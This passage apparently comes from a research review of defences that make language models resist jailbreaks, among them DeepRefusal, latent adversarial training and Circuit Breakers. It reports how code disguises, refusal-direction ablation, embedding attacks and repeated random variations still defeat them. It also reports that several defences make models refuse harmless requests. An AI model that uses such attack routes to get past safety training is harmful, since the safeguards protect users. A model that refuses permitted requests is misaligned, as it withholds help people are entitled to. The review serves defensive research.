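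The protection against code didn't extend to every model. On Mistral, the code attack still succeeded on 73.5% of requests after DeepRefusal, down from 86.5%. DeepRefusal protected better against requests in other languages. On Llama-3, the success rate of direct requests in five languages, including Tamil and Marathi, fell from 20–29% to below 1%.

DeepRefusal takes one forward and one backward pass per update. MMLU scores barely changed, but Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10. Refusal training alone produced most of the same drop. More frequent ablation made the model refuse more harmless requests. With ablation everywhere, it refused up to half of a deliberately difficult set.

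Computing the direction only once is risky because training can move refusal to a different direction. On the defended Llama-2, ablating the original model's direction never worked, but ablating a direction computed from the defended model worked 37% of the time. Recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, might help. Xie and colleagues got worse results when they tried this on Llama-3, which they attribute to unstable directions. Yu and colleagues did not have this problem, and nobody has explained the difference.

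### Letting the perturbation take any direction

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, doesn't choose a direction in advance. As described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), each step searches for a perturbation $\delta$ of limited length that makes a given harmful answer likely, then trains the model to behave well despite it. With $y$ for the refusal and $\tilde{y}$ for the harmful answer, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes the objective in a form equivalent to

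$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \big[ -\log P_\theta(y \mid h + \delta) + \log P_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid h + \delta) \big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\epsilon$ for the length limit.

Fixing the direction avoids this inner search, which raises LAT's total to 11 forward and 11 backward passes per update. It also removes the need for sample harmful answers and trains the model against a change that real jailbreaks are known to cause, whereas a free search may find an internal state that no text produces. However, the model is trained against only one weakness, and any error in the direction carries over into the defence.

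*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) has the best comparison so far. Coalson and Hong ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR separately against each defended model, so those attacks could adapt to the defence, and added three attacks that don't optimise against the target. They left out ReFAT because they couldn't reliably reproduce its published results. The table gives average success over the six prompt attacks, then success under ablation of the difference-of-means direction. "Begun answers" is refusal training with harmful openings and no internal attack, and "several directions" is Coalson and Hong's own method.

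| Defence | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B (prompts only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9%, 92.0% | 40.9%, 91.0% | 47.5%, 60.0% | 28.5% |
| Begun answers | 2.2%, 2.0% | 2.6%, 1.5% | 39.6%, 42.5% | 9.0% |
| LAT | 2.0%, 51.5% | 3.3%, 56.5% | 3.2%, 0.0% | 0.6% |
| DeepRefusal | 1.8%, 16.0% | 2.5%, 0.0% | 7.4%, 9.0% | 2.7% |
| Several directions | 0.5%, 0.0% | 1.1%, 0.0% | 4.6%, 0.0% | 1.1% |

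A model can resist prompt attacks without resisting ablation, or the reverse. After LAT, ablation still made Llama-3 answer half of the harmful requests, but prompt attacks succeeded only 2% of the time. When Xie and colleagues trained on ablation without partly written answers, the model resisted ablation but remained vulnerable to GCG. Ranking defences by resistance to ablation would place LAT far below DeepRefusal on Llama-3, although the two resist prompt attacks about equally well.

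On the two smallest models in the table, training on begun answers protected against prompts almost as well as the internal methods did. On the two largest it did much worse, so internal training seems to add the most protection there. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, and both are small by current standards. Coalson and Hong also tested a more recent model, Granite 4.1 8B, on which DeepRefusal cut the average attack success rate from 46.0% to 0.7%. None of their models was trained in step-by-step reasoning.

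These defences reduced usefulness more in this evaluation than their inventors reported. On 50 harmless prompts that sound harmful, DeepRefusal lowered compliance from 98% to 70% on Llama-3 and from 94% to 38% on Granite. Some of the protection may therefore come from the models refusing more prompts of every kind. Coalson and Hong's method kept compliance at 92% on Llama-3 and 100% on Granite, but its training data included other prompts from the same test.

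### What one direction leaves out

Prompt attacks move a model's activations away from refusal but otherwise have little in common. *Centered Ablation* (2026) measured how eight jailbreak templates shift activations. All eight lowered the projection on the refusal direction, but the average cosine between their shifts was only about 0.3. If the shifts were equally long and shared only the movement against refusal, that movement would make up about 30% of each shift's squared length, and training on ablation would never expose the model to the other 70%.

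Attacks disguised as code are the clearest gap in this protection. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with LAT, ReFAT and DeepRefusal. They scored replies for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Against GCG, the original models scored 30 to 63 and the defended ones 4 to 10. Against CodeChameleon, which hides the request in code, the scores fell only from 22–26 to 19–23. A multilingual attack lost most of its effect, so the language failures that Yu and colleagues noticed may be less general than they feared.

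Chua and colleagues found that code disguises suppress both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. A model trained to refuse without the refusal direction may have learned to depend on the harmfulness signal, which the disguises also remove. That can't be the whole explanation, because LAT could suppress both directions and did no better. Chen and colleagues instead blame LAT's search, which keeps finding similar states because it always aims for a given harmful answer.

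Their alternative has no target answer. It learns a set of perturbations at an early layer and looks at the average shift $c_k$ that each one causes at a later layer. The search makes these shifts large and different by maximising the nuclear norm of the matrix whose columns they form, which is the sum of its singular values $\sigma_i$:

$$\lVert [c_1, \dots, c_K] \rVert_* = \sum_i \sigma_i$$

Two shifts of length 3 score 4.24 if they point the same way and 6 if they are perpendicular, so the search scores higher when it finds a new kind of shift. Some of the resulting perturbations made the model answer in code, while others made it answer in another language or play a role. Training against them lowered the CodeChameleon scores to between 6 and 9.

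Chen and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the number of perturbations, since the 64 most dissimilar ones protected a Qwen model as well as all 512. However, they did not test 64 similar ones as a control. Their comparison with LAT also changes both the number of perturbations and the target, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. Still, the large gain on code is good evidence that the older defences were trained against too narrow a range of failures.

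Coalson and Hong instead train against a growing set of refusal directions. They find one direction, train the model to refuse with that direction ablated, then find the next and train with both ablated, continuing for ten rounds. On Llama-3, ablating all ten directions after training raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. When they ablated only the newest direction in each round, the final rate of harmful answers was 97%, because the model could keep relying on the earlier directions.

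The benefit against prompts was smaller. Averaged over five models, prompt attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time against their method, 2.1% against LAT and 3.3% against DeepRefusal, and the difference from LAT could be due to chance. The gain was clearest against PAIR, whose success rate never exceeded 4% against their method but reached 17.5% against LAT and 26% against DeepRefusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that, in a model with 1 billion parameters, more varied opening words in the refusal examples can also make refusal harder to ablate, without any internal attack in training.

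### Circuit Breakers and adaptive attackers

The Circuit Breaker defence targets the harmful answer instead of the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped invent GCG, reason that every successful attack must lead the model through the internal states that produce harmful text. If training disrupts those states, how the attacker reached them shouldn't matter.

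Their main technique, Representation Rerouting, runs the original model and the model in training on the same text. If $h_0$ and $h$ are their activations, the loss on harmful answers and the loss on ordinary text are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h_0, h)\big), \qquad L_{\text{ordinary}} = \lVert h_0 - h \rVert$$

Training therefore makes the activations for harmful answers perpendicular to their original directions and leaves the rest unchanged. If the trained model starts a harmful answer, it tends to stop or produce nonsense. The training doesn't use any attacks, internal or textual.

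Training by Zou and colleagues cut the average attack success rate across ten tests from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. The tests included GCG, edits to the models' internal representation of refusal, and a search over unconstrained input embeddings, which the researchers treated as a stand-in for the worst case. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1. The researchers limit their claims to single-turn conversations, and protection was weaker for categories of harm unlike those in the training data.

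Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, attacked both Circuit Breaker models through their input embeddings and succeeded on 100% of requests, compared with the 9.6% and 15.7% first reported. This refutes the claim that the models are robust to embedding attacks. However, the attack also succeeded on 100% of requests against three ordinary models, so it can't show whether Circuit Breakers help against text attacks. Users also can't enter arbitrary embeddings through a chat window.

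Tests with text prompts found that Circuit Breaker training helps but leaves gaps. IRIS, which adds a refusal term to the search, succeeded on 25% of requests to the Llama-3 Circuit Breaker model. Xie and colleagues measured a 46% success rate for their code attack on that model, compared with 87% on the original Llama-3. The rate was 15% on the Mistral Circuit Breaker model, although DeepRefusal had barely helped on Mistral. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, small activation edits had almost no effect on a Circuit Breaker model, so testing with those edits would have missed these weaknesses.

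An outside test, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, found that refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, whose prompts are designed to sound suspicious. One refused prompt asked for help getting Covid treatment "without breaking the law". Zou and colleagues had measured a rise from 2.2% to only 6.2% on ordinary user queries. The testers also reported a moderate vulnerability to a changed output target. A critic in *breaking circuit breakers*, the discussion of their post, objected that this finding rested on a single example. Another comment there reported that someone had jailbroken Cygnet, a model with Circuit Breakers and probably further safety training, within three hours. Every text attack in the original paper had a 0% success rate against Cygnet.

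Adaptive attacks have also defeated detectors based on internal activations, as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports.

Repeated attempts alone can undo much of a defence. Coalson and Hong let an attacker try up to 7,200 random variations of each request to Llama-2 7B. At least one variation worked for 98% of requests to the original model, 24% after DeepRefusal, 20% after LAT and 14% after training against several directions. On the same model, the six prompt attacks had average success rates below 2% against all three defences.
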